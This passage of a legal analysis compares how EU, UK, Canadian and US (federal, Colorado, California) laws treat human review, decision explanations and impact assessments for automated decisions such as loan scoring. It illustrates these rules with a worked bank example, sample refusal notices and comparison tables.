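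The British act, unlike the EU's text, also defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives more practical detail in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the act. Under this guidance, reviewers should check the system's recommendation instead of applying it routinely, have the authority and competence to go against it, and consider additional factors. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

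Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision when a federal system is at Level III or above. For these systems, the April 2023 text also requires specific points in the process at which a person intervenes. The threshold roughly follows how lasting the harm is. The directive associates Level II with effects that are likely to be reversible and short-term, and Level III with effects that are difficult to reverse.

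The Canadian rule has the advantage that a department cannot avoid it by offering an appeal, because an official must make every decision, including those that nobody would have contested. But an official who approves every recommendation has still formally made every final decision. Beyond its requirements for documentation and training, the directive does not specify what officials must read before signing or how to tell whether they made a decision or only signed.

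### The proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The European Commission's GDPR omnibus proposal of November 2025 would instead provide that organisations may take such decisions if one of the same three exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The Commission justifies the change on grounds of legal certainty.

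The proposal also alters the contract exception, so that a solely automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. This would probably affect the bank more than the change from prohibition to permission, because the three grounds stay the same either way. At present, it is hard for the bank to claim that automatic refusals are necessary, because its clerks could make the decisions. Under the proposal, it could refuse applicants through its website and have a person review only the cases of those who ask, instead of having a clerk on every file.

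The member states, negotiating through the Council, initially resisted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, found that the first Council compromise appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, restores the wording about a person's right and repeats the safeguards of human intervention, expressing a view and contesting the decision. But part of the Commission's proposal returned in recital 38, which uses its looser reading of necessity. Under that reading, the fact that a human could also take the decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it.

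That draft came off the agenda of a meeting of the member states' ambassadors because too few governments supported it, and Ireland took over the negotiations (Tar, *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*, 2026). The member states reached a common position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's account of that position, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but not automated decisions. The June draft is therefore a guide to the governments' thinking on Article 22, though the October wording may differ.

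Parliament had not settled its position by 22 October, so negotiations between the two institutions could not begin. Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June that largely preserves safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). National leaders had asked in March for agreement on all pending simplification packages before the end of 2026. Until the institutions agree on a text, the current Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply.

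### What counts as proof that a review was real

| Law | When a person must act | What can show that the review was real |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, or on request if the contract or consent exception applies | Evidence of the reviewers' competence and their actual influence on outcomes |
| EU AI Act | While the high-risk system is in use | The system's design and instructions, the choice and training of overseers, and logs |
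| Colorado | On request, after an adverse outcome | Records showing that the reviewer met each part of the definition |
| California | Before the decision, if the business wants to stay outside the rules | The reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority |
| United Kingdom | On request, after a solely automated decision | Reviewers' ability to demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the output |
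| Canada | Before the decision, at Levels III and IV | The fact that an official made the final decision, with training records |

Most of this proof concerns the reviewer's job description, training and authority to overrule the system. A bank can assemble it before receiving any applications. Evidence of how reviewers handled real cases is harder to produce, and Uber lost its case because it lacked such evidence.

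The records the laws require would often lack such evidence. Colorado's act requires deployers to keep, for three years, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. Its examples are version numbers, change logs and documentation of mitigation measures, none of which would show whether an appeals officer opened the payslips. The AI Act is again strictest on remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified each result. For a loan model, it does not expressly require a log of whether the clerk agreed with the score, or why.

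Under SCHUFA and the British guidance, the pattern of outcomes also matters. If almost every low score ends in refusal, or reviewers almost never disagree with the system, a court or regulator has reason to suspect that the decisions are automated in practice. This pattern is easy to check, but a very accurate model would produce it too. Under the British guidance, it also matters whether reviewers can show how they assessed the cases.

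None of these tests of real review requires an organisation to count how many of its reviewers' overrides were correct. A bank could make its review look independent by encouraging clerks to override more scores. Their rate of agreement with the scores would fall even if most of the extra overrides were wrong.

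## What the laws require in an explanation

The laws require three kinds of explanation, for different readers. General information describes a system to everyone it may affect, usually before any decision. Reasons for a decision concern one person's case, such as why a bank refused a loan, and the applicant needs them to contest the refusal. Technical information goes from the system's provider to its deployer so that, for example, a bank's clerks can interpret a score.

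One kind of explanation cannot replace another. A bank's website might accurately list the data its model uses, but a refused applicant who read it would still not know whether a short credit history or a high card balance had led to the refusal.

| Law | General information | Reasons for one decision | Technical information for the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | The logic involved and the likely consequences | On request, how the system used this person's data | None |
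| EU AI Act | Notice that a high-risk system is in use (Article 26) | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | Instructions for use (Article 13) |
| US federal credit law | None | The principal reasons | None |
| Colorado | A notice before use | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days | The developer's documentation |
| California | A detailed notice before use | On request, the output and how the business used it | None specific to explanations |

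### Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR

The GDPR requires organisations that make solely automated decisions about people to give them information at two points. Under Articles 13 and 14, an organisation must disclose that it makes such decisions when it collects a person's data, or soon afterwards if the data come from elsewhere. It must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and likely consequences for the person. This information can only be general, because the organisation has not yet made a decision about the person. Under Article 15, people can ask for the same information later, including after a decision, and the organisation normally has a month to answer.

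The duty to explain the logic covers "at least" the decisions that fall under Article 22. If a clerk takes a real part in refusing an application, the applicant can still obtain a copy of their personal data, but may have no right to an explanation of how the model used that data.

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR use the same phrase about the logic involved in automated decisions, so it was unclear whether Article 15 gives a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The GDPR mentions such an explanation only in its preamble. The question reached the EU Court of Justice in a case from Austria.

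### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. The agency gave CK a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this did not enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

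CK then tried to have that ruling enforced, but the City of Vienna considered that the agency had already provided enough. The administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the agency still owed her. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data the agency had processed, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
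- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over an algorithm is not enough. A detailed description of every step is not enough either, as the Swiss legal website datenrecht.ch notes.

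The judgment requires an explanation that is easier to understand than a full formula but more informative than a list of factors. In the loan case, a formula with a hundred coefficients would contain everything that determined the score, but few applicants could tell from it whether their short credit history mattered. A sentence such as "we consider your income, credit history and card balance" is easy to read but leaves out how the bank used that information.

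The judgment makes explanations easier to understand, but it does less for applicants who want to check them. The Vienna court had wanted the expert's list because it saw no other way to verify what the agency said. If a bank claims that a longer credit history would have brought approval, the applicant cannot test this without access to the model. (Whether explanation methods give accurate answers is a separate question, which researchers have tested.)

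The Court held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled out such a general exclusion under the GDPR. The procedure may be slow. In her dispute over a 10-euro contract, CK won her first ruling in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her.

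### What the provider must tell the bank

Article 13 of the AI Act deals with the technical information. Providers must design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions for use, which the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines as information about matters such as the system's intended purpose and proper use. For the loan model, the instructions would have to cover:

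- the intended purpose, and the level of accuracy the bank can expect;
- known circumstances in which using the model may create risks;
- where applicable, the model's technical capacity to provide information that helps explain a score;
- where appropriate, its performance for specific groups, such as applicants with short credit histories;
- the human oversight measures, including any that help clerks interpret scores.

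The qualifications "where applicable" and "where appropriate" give the provider some discretion. A provider that has never measured the model's accuracy for short credit histories may argue that it has nothing to report. The article requires enough transparency for appropriate use, but it does not ban models that are hard to interpret. A provider of such a model might try to meet the requirement with a separate tool that estimates how much each input contributed to the score.

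None of this goes to the applicant. The bank receives the instructions and has no duty under Article 13 to pass them on.

### Article 86 and its start date

Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation from the deployer if the decision was based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

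Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one, so it mainly adds to the GDPR by covering decisions in which a person took a real part. If a clerk examined the file before refusing an application, the applicant probably cannot use Article 15 of the GDPR to learn about the system's logic but could use Article 86. This closes a gap in the GDPR, under which a bank could reduce its duty to explain by adding a human reviewer.

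The Act does not define "main elements", so it is unclear how much detail an explanation must give. A bank might reply that the model gave a score of 41, that the clerk found no reason to depart from it, and that the bank does not lend below 50. This would describe the model's role accurately, but the applicant would not know what lowered the score and would have little to contest. The reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests that courts may expect more, though that judgment interpreted a different law. Article 86 also sets no deadline for the reply.

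The start date of Article 86 is less clear than those of the other duties. Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date. On a literal reading, that date still applies to Article 86, because the postponed rules on oversight, instructions for use and FRIAs are all in Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX, on enforcement and remedies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are also in Chapter III. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense until 2 December 2027, the date the AI Omnibus sets for loan scoring. After that date the argument no longer works, although the exemption for older systems whose design has not changed may still protect some banks.

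### Principal reasons in American credit law

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether or not they use software. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of an adverse action, such as a refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

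The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender cannot just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of credit history" without saying that the history was too short.

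The commentary accepts several ways of finding the principal reasons in a points-based scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the cut-off. Another compares them with the average for all applicants. Suppose the bank's model has three factors and a cut-off of 50 points:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average at or just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
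|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 8 | 15 | 14 |
| Card balance relative to the limit | 9 | 13 | 18 |
| Income | 24 | 23 | 28 |
| Total | 41 | 51 | 60 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, the applicant falls furthest short on credit history (7 points), followed by card balance (4 points). Compared with all applicants, the largest shortfall is in card balance (9 points), followed by credit history (6 points). If the bank gave only one reason, its advice to the applicant would depend on the comparison group, even though both methods are accepted.

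Many machine-learning models do not assign a fixed number of points to each factor, because the effect of a card balance may depend on income and dozens of other inputs. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, the Bureau warned lenders against ticking a box on the official sample form when none of the listed reasons reflects the real one.

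The bureau has since withdrawn dozens of guidance documents, in May 2025, so its earlier circulars may not show what it will enforce now. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, not from the circulars, so a lender that cannot explain its model would still risk breaking the law even if the bureau were unlikely to act.

### Colorado's notice within 30 days

Colorado's new act requires deployers to give notice before they use the technology, and a prominent public posting can serve as that notice. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The deployer must also explain the person's rights and how to obtain the system's name, version and developer, as well as the types and sources of personal data used.

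The statute does not expressly require the deployer to state why the outcome was adverse. The attorney general's draft rules add this. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the draft of 11 August, a deployer must describe the principal reasons specifically. Some further requirements depend on the case:

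- If a reason rests on an inference, the deployer must identify both the inference and the data behind it.
- If a reason rests on a score, the deployer must disclose the score.
- If one item led to automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580, the deployer must say so.
- If information was missing, the deployer must state what it would need to decide.

A deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision does not comply. This rule resembles the federal bureau's 2022 position but would extend it to housing, jobs and education.

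The loan case is partly an exception. Colorado's new act drops the conditional exemptions that earlier legislation gave some federally regulated entities (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), but a lender whose federal notice also meets the state requirements does not have to send a second one. Under the August draft, the lender would only have to add the information on the system, the data and the applicant's rights, and send everything within 30 days of the decision. It would not have to follow the state's detailed rules on disclosing scores and inferences. The statute seems to require the combined notice to describe the system's role as well, so a careful bank would include a sentence on that.

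The rules are not settled. The department published a revised draft on 6 October, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a public hearing for 26 October. Consumer groups led by EPIC, a privacy organisation, pressed for stronger rules at the hearing stage. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups, including banks, raised possible conflicts with existing laws.

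One dispute is over when a deployer must give the notice. Crenshaw objects that the October draft presumes a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and the outcome was consistent with it. The presumption would apply even if a clerk studied the payslips and independently reached the same conclusion as the model. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation and removes an incentive to have people review decisions.

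The objection has some force, since competent reviewers would often agree with an accurate model. But a clerk who merely copied the score would leave the same pattern, and only the bank has the records to tell the two apart. The draft lets the bank rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information. If the bank fails to rebut it, it has to send a notice, which is a fairly small burden for a bank that already sends one under federal law.

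Crenshaw also opposes naming every data source and disclosing final scores, arguing that people could use the scores to reverse-engineer a model. This argument is stronger against disclosing scores in bulk than against giving applicants their own, because one applicant's score reveals little about a model. A year of scores from many applicants, which the Vienna expert requested, would reveal much more.

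### California's right of access

California requires more detail before the decision, and afterwards people have to ask for an explanation. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, the notice given before the system is used must describe the categories of personal information that affect the output, the type of output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, and what part a human plays. It must also describe the alternative process for people who opt out.

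After a decision, a person can ask the business to disclose the system's specific purpose, how it processed their information (including the parameters and the output), the outcome, and how the business used the output or plans to use it again. These duties would rarely help someone refused a loan, because federal financial privacy law often governs a borrower's data. They could matter more to a prospective tenant rejected by a large landlord's software without human involvement.

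Like Article 15 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act, the right of access gives nothing to people who do not know about it. Colorado requires disclosure to everyone who receives an adverse outcome, and federal law at least requires lenders to notify every applicant they refuse.

### Three notices for the same refusal

Suppose the applicant in the points example has a credit history of 14 months and a card balance at 90% of the limit. The European version below assumes that the bank's website refused the loan automatically and that the applicant then made a request under Article 15 of the GDPR:

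> We used a computer model to decide on your application, and no employee took part. The model used your monthly income of €2,400 from your application, and your 14-month credit history and card balance (90% of your limit) from the credit agency Example GmbH. It compares these details with the repayment records of earlier borrowers and gives points for each. You received 41 points, and we refuse applications below 50. Your short credit history lowered your score the most, followed by your card balance. With a five-year history and no other change, you would have received 52 points. You may ask an employee to reconsider the decision, and you may also give us your views and contest the result.

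This notice would probably satisfy the judgment, because the applicant learns which data the bank used and how they affected the result. The notice omits the formula, the model's name and developer, and any evidence that the claim about a five-year history is true.

Under federal law in the United States, the central part of the bank's letter could be much shorter:

> We cannot approve your loan application. The principal reasons are the length of your credit history and the balance on your credit cards compared with your limit.

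The letter would also need standard wording on equal credit opportunity. If the bank used a credit report, the letter would have to include the agency's details, any credit score the bank relied on, and the applicant's right to dispute the report. The applicant wouldn't learn that a model was involved, how much each factor mattered, or what change would have led to approval. Federal credit law also doesn't give the applicant a right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

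In Colorado, the bank could add a paragraph to the federal letter. Here a clerk made the final decision:

> An automated system scored your application, and an employee considered the score before refusing the loan. You can find the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, at the link below or by calling us. You may request your personal data and have factual errors corrected. You may also request a review of our decision, to the extent commercially reasonable, by a trained person with the power to change it. The link explains how to do this.

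The applicant now knows about the system and the possibility of review, and can trace a wrong income figure to its source. The combined letter still leaves out what the applicant could change to get the loan, and the August draft would not require the bank to include its own model's score of 41.

All three notices omit the model's known weaknesses. The provider may have warned the bank that scores are unreliable for people with short credit histories, and both the AI Act and Colorado's statute require providers to disclose such known limitations. But none of the three regimes expressly requires the bank to repeat the warning to the applicant, who would have good reason to cite it in an appeal.

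## Where the legal duties conflict on paper

A bank can usually fulfil the duties to assess, oversee and explain together. Clerks learn from the impact assessment which scores to doubt, and when they write down their reasons, the bank can explain a refusal more easily. But in six places, the wording of one duty weakens another or makes it harder to meet.

### A reviewer can cost the applicant other rights

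Several laws give people rights over decisions that software makes alone. If a bank's website has been refusing applicants by itself and the bank then has a competent clerk review every file, applicants lose the right to contest the refusal under Article 22 of the GDPR, and probably the right to an explanation of the model's logic under Article 15. People lose more in California. A business there must normally offer either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, but it doesn't have to offer either if it has a qualifying reviewer.

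| Law | Words that trigger the duties | Does a competent clerk on every file remove them? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Yes, though applicants can still obtain their personal data |
| United Kingdom | "no meaningful human involvement" | Yes |
| California | "without human involvement" | Yes |
| Colorado | "materially influence" | Only if the bank can show that the score played a minor part |
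| EU AI Act, Article 86 | "on the basis of the output" | No, if the clerk relied on the score |
| US federal credit law | None, since it covers every refusal of credit | No |

Under Article 86, European applicants whose file a clerk examined will regain the right to an explanation, but not the right to contest the decision. If a clerk misread the payslips and refused the application, the applicant could find out the main elements of the decision but would depend on the bank's own complaints procedure to have it reconsidered.

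Whether Colorado's act applies depends on how much the system's output influences the decision. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) notes that the act has no general exclusion for decisions that a person reviews. The law firm adds that a deployer might still argue that the act does not apply if a person examines every output alongside the inputs and applies independent judgement.

How easily that argument succeeds depends on the attorney general's rules. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put forward two possible standards. Both presumed influence if the clerk reviewed a score and reached a consistent outcome, but they differed in the evidence that would rebut this:

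- **Standard 1** looked for judgement independent of the score. The bank could show, for example, that the clerk recorded a view before seeing the score, or never saw it.
- **Standard 2** looked at the other information. The bank could show that the clerk independently reviewed substantial evidence that supported the outcome, and had the authority and expertise to decide.

A clerk who sees a score of 41, reads the payslips, finds the income modest and refuses the loan would probably satisfy Standard 2. The bank would struggle to meet Standard 1, because the clerk saw the score before reading the payslips. Standard 2 is easier to administer, but it does not test whether the clerk would have read the payslips more favourably without the score.

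The department chose Standard 2 in its October draft. Crenshaw welcomed the choice but wanted the presumption narrowed further. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November. The adopted rule still presumes influence when the deployer reviews a score before or during the decision. Staney adds that to rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence of what else the decision-maker looked at, whether they could disagree, and how much time they had.

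Crenshaw's argument that the presumption discourages human review has a weakness. An exemption for reviewed decisions rewards a business for having a reviewer, no matter how many errors the reviewer misses. Applicants whose reviewer made a mistake are among those who most need an explanation and an appeal.

Courts can reduce the problem by interpreting "solely" and "involvement" according to what reviewers do in actual cases, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber. Applicants then keep their rights when the human review is only a token one. This interpretation doesn't help an applicant whose clerk took a real part in the decision and got it wrong. The GDPR omnibus proposal would make the contrast odder still by letting banks automate refusals more freely. A bank that dismissed its clerks would then owe applicants a human review on request, while a bank that kept them would not.

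### Oversight counted as a safeguard without proof

The bank's FRIA must include "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures", and its DPIA must list "the measures envisaged to address the risks". Neither requirement calls for evidence that a measure works.

Suppose the model gives a failing score each year to 100 applicants who would have repaid, and the bank names review by its clerks as the safeguard. The bank wrongly refuses 20 of these applicants if the clerks correct 80 of the scores, and 95 if they correct 5. In either case, the bank could write the same text in its DPIA and conclude that it need not consult the data protection authority. Because the AI Omnibus lets deployers cross-refer between the two assessments, an untested claim in the DPIA can also end up in the FRIA.

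The GDPR supports a stricter reading. Article 5(2) requires an organisation to be able to show that it follows the data protection principles, and Article 35(11) requires it to revisit the assessment at least when the risk changes. If a bank lowered its risk rating because clerks review the scores, an authority could therefore ask it to justify the lower rating. The bank could test the clerks by giving them old files of loans whose outcome it knows, with some of the scores altered, and counting how many of the altered scores they catch.

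The FRIA is due before first use, so evidence from live operation has to wait, and a small public body may be unable to run experiments beforehand. A deployer without evidence can still record that the effect of its oversight is unknown, and treat the risk as unmitigated until it has evidence.

Colorado, by contrast, no longer requires an impact assessment, but deployers must keep records that demonstrate compliance. ZwillGen infers that these will probably include the system's inputs and outputs and logs of human review. A Colorado lender may so have better evidence about its reviewers than a European lender has, but it has no duty to analyse that evidence.

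### The bank owes the explanation and the provider holds the information

In Colorado, the bank must describe "the role the covered ADMT [automated decision-making technology] played" in a refusal, but the developer may protect its trade secrets. The developer might give the bank only a score of 41, arguing that the factors behind each score are confidential.

The Colorado General Assembly partly protected the bank in this situation. The bank must provide details of the system and its data only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information" from the developer, but that limit does not apply to the description of the system's role. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules, a deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons does not comply, but the draft does not require it to disclose a trade secret. A bank that knows the reasons could therefore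 withhold them as a trade secret without breaching the rules if it notifies the applicant, while a bank whose provider never disclosed them would be in breach.

The duties are compatible if one separates the method, including source code and model weights, from its result in a single case. The fact that a short credit history and a high card balance lowered one applicant's score reveals little about the code or the weights. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review makes this distinction, since the reviewer needs the principal factors but not the code or the weights. The August draft also made it by requiring a developer that relied on trade secrecy to name its legal authority and supply sufficient information in another form.

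Providers have a legitimate worry that a bank receiving the factors behind 50,000 scores could learn a good deal about the model and might use this to build its own. A confidentiality clause in the contract would address most of that concern while still keeping refused applicants informed.

European law covers the relationship between the bank and its supplier less well. Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the decision, but the provider's instructions have to cover the model's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable". The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which an authority or court examines the alleged secret, helps an applicant who seeks information but gives the bank no comparable way to get it from its supplier.

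The European Union's AI Omnibus strengthened the original provider's duty to share information with a new provider under Article 25 of the AI Act. A company becomes the new provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. The original provider must then, where relevant, give it technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A bank that rebrands a scoring model therefore has a stronger claim to test it than a bank that only uses it, but it also takes on all the duties of a provider.

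A bank should therefore agree with the vendor on access to the factors before it buys. An indemnity is a poor substitute, and in Colorado it may be unenforceable. According to Ogletree Deakins, the new act voids contract terms that shield a developer or deployer from liability for its own discrimination violations.

Even a cooperative provider may have little to share. The developer must disclose "known limitations", but a short list could mean that the model is good or that nobody tested it. The Colorado Department of Law asked in August whether developers who did no testing should have to say so. That requirement would resolve the ambiguity with almost no extra work.

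### Testing for discrimination requires sensitive data

To find out whether its model disadvantages an ethnic minority, the bank needs to know which applicants belong to that minority. But the GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing "special categories of personal data", which include ethnic origin, religion and health. Guessing ethnic origin from surnames does not avoid the prohibition, because the guess can itself be special category data. Sex and age are not special categories, so the bank can test for bias by sex or age under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

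The AI Act originally had an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which matched their duty to examine their data for bias. The exception did not cover deployers, although a deployer such as a bank can introduce bias through the cut-off it chooses or the way its clerks treat borderline scores.

The European Union replaced the exception with a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, as well as to providers and deployers of other AI. They may process sensitive data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A recital mentions tools that score applications for public permits or licences. The bank must meet six conditions:

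1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical limits prevent re-use, and the bank applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the bank documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The bank deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
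6. The bank's processing records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The bank could, for instance, ask a sample of applicants for their ethnic origin on a separate form, store the answers under code numbers where no loan clerk can see them, and compare the scores of people from different ethnic groups who have similar incomes and repayment records.

The bank holds the applicants' data and the provider holds the model, but the ban on access by other parties stops the bank from sending the provider its sensitive data. An outside auditor may also count as another party. The bank can still run the test itself and give the provider only aggregate results, such as an average score that is ten points lower for one group at the same income. Once the bank has corrected a bias and deleted the data, it needs a new sample to check whether the bias returns in the next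 version of the model.

Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that data protection authorities supported the general aim of the Omnibus but raised substantive concerns about several measures, beginning with this one. A file of loan applicants' ethnic origins is dangerous if it leaks or someone uses it to decide on loans. The legislators answered that detecting and correcting bias is "a substantial public interest". The six conditions are a reasonable compromise, since a bank that does not collect the data may be discriminating without knowing it.

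However, the last sentence of Article 4a rules out any duty to carry out such tests under the deployer's exception. The bank must name the risks to particular groups in its FRIA, but it does not have to measure them first. Colorado's act no longer requires deployers to assess discrimination risks either, though Ogletree Deakins advises employers to continue bias audits because they can still be held liable for discrimination.

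### Two sets of reasons for one refusal

When a model and a clerk decide together, the model's score and the clerk's judgment may be based on different factors. In the loan case, the model takes off points mainly for a short credit history. The clerk, who has also read the payslips, is more concerned that the applicant's income varies from month to month.

If the bank cites only the credit history, the applicant may wait two years, apply again and face the same objection to their income. If it cites only the income, the applicant has no reason to question the score. Article 86 requires the bank to explain "the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken". The natural reading is that the bank must give both the model's factors, as part of the role, and the clerk's reasons, as part of the main elements. But a bank could also answer the first part by saying only that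 it used a score.

The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law was ambiguous on the same point. One provision called for the principal reasons for the adverse outcome, and another for the principal reasons why the system influenced the decision. In one of the draft's examples, a private school combines software with scores from staff who interview applicants. The sample notice mentions the interview, but the only principal reasons it gives are the academic record and the inferences on which the software based its rejection. Applicants with low interview scores would not learn of those scores from the notice.

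American credit law has long had a more precise rule. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the lender gives the scored factors. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a clerk then refused, the lender gives the clerk's reasons. If the score neither passed nor failed the applicant and a clerk then refused, the reasons must come from both. European and Colorado regulators could adopt this rule with little change.

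The rule depends on clerks giving their own reasons. A clerk who fills in the form after seeing the model's factors may copy them, and experiments described later suggest that showing people such explanations can also weaken their review. Recording a provisional view before opening the score would help with both problems, and the record is the kind of evidence that Colorado's Standard 1 recognised. This approach takes longer, because the clerk has to assess every file from the beginning.

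### Updates that overtake the documents

An impact assessment, a training course and a notice each describe a system at one date, so a later update can make them inaccurate. Colorado's act requires the developer to give notice, "within a reasonable time", of any update that it knows or should know is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance. Public release notes are enough if the developer alerts each deployer to them. The act does not expressly require the deployer to retrain its reviewers afterwards.

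On 1 March, the loan model's provider releases a new version that gives people with short credit histories six points fewer on average. On 10 March, an applicant scores 47 and is refused. In February, the same applicant might have scored 53 and passed. The clerk has no reason to suspect the score, because the training material describes the earlier version, and the bank doesn't read the release notes until 20 March. By the time the applicant asks for a review in April, the provider has corrected the fault, and the appeals officer is looking at a third version.

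The explanation should describe the version that produced the score of 47. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports this, since the agency had to describe the procedure it actually applied. The appeals officer, however, should decide on the evidence in the file and can treat a new score as additional information. The bank must therefore record the version with each decision. Colorado's three-year records may include version identifiers, but the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would expire long before a dispute like CK's ended.

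Requiring a new assessment for each update would be expensive if the provider retrains the model every month, and it could discourage useful corrections. The EU's transitional rules already discourage them, because an older system loses its exemption from the high-risk rules if its design changes significantly. A provider that discovers in 2028 that its model underrates immigrants could lose the exemption by redesigning the model, but would keep it by leaving the fault in place.

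### Which conflicts guidance can cure

Two rules truly contradict each other only if no way of using the system would satisfy both. Trade secrecy is the only possible example, and only when a provider may lawfully refuse to disclose even the principal factors behind a score. The bank must then stop using the model or break its duty to explain. In two other cases, it is possible to comply with both rules, but complying with each hinders the other's aim. The rest are drafting gaps, where legislators did not say how one duty affects another.

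| Conflict | Type | What a regulator can do by guidance or rules | What needs legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer removes rights | Drafting gap in the EU, deliberate choice in California | Require evidence from real files that reviewers take part | A right to a second review when a person was involved in the first |
| Unproven oversight | Drafting gap | Ask in templates what evidence supports each safeguard | A minimum standard that oversight must meet before launch |
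| Trade secrecy | Contradiction if the provider withholds the principal factors | Define principal factors as outside the secret | In the EU, a deployer's right to the factors behind each score |
| Sensitive data for bias tests | Competing costs | Clarify "strictly necessary" and whether auditors are "other parties" | A duty on deployers to test |
| Two sets of reasons | Drafting gap | Adopt the American rule for combined decisions | Probably nothing |
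| Updates | Competing costs | Set thresholds for reassessment and retraining | An end date for the exemption of older private systems |

Several of these fixes are easier in Colorado, where the attorney general can write binding rules, than in Europe, where guidance can interpret the AI Act but cannot add to it. The AI Office could still ask for evidence in the final FRIA template.

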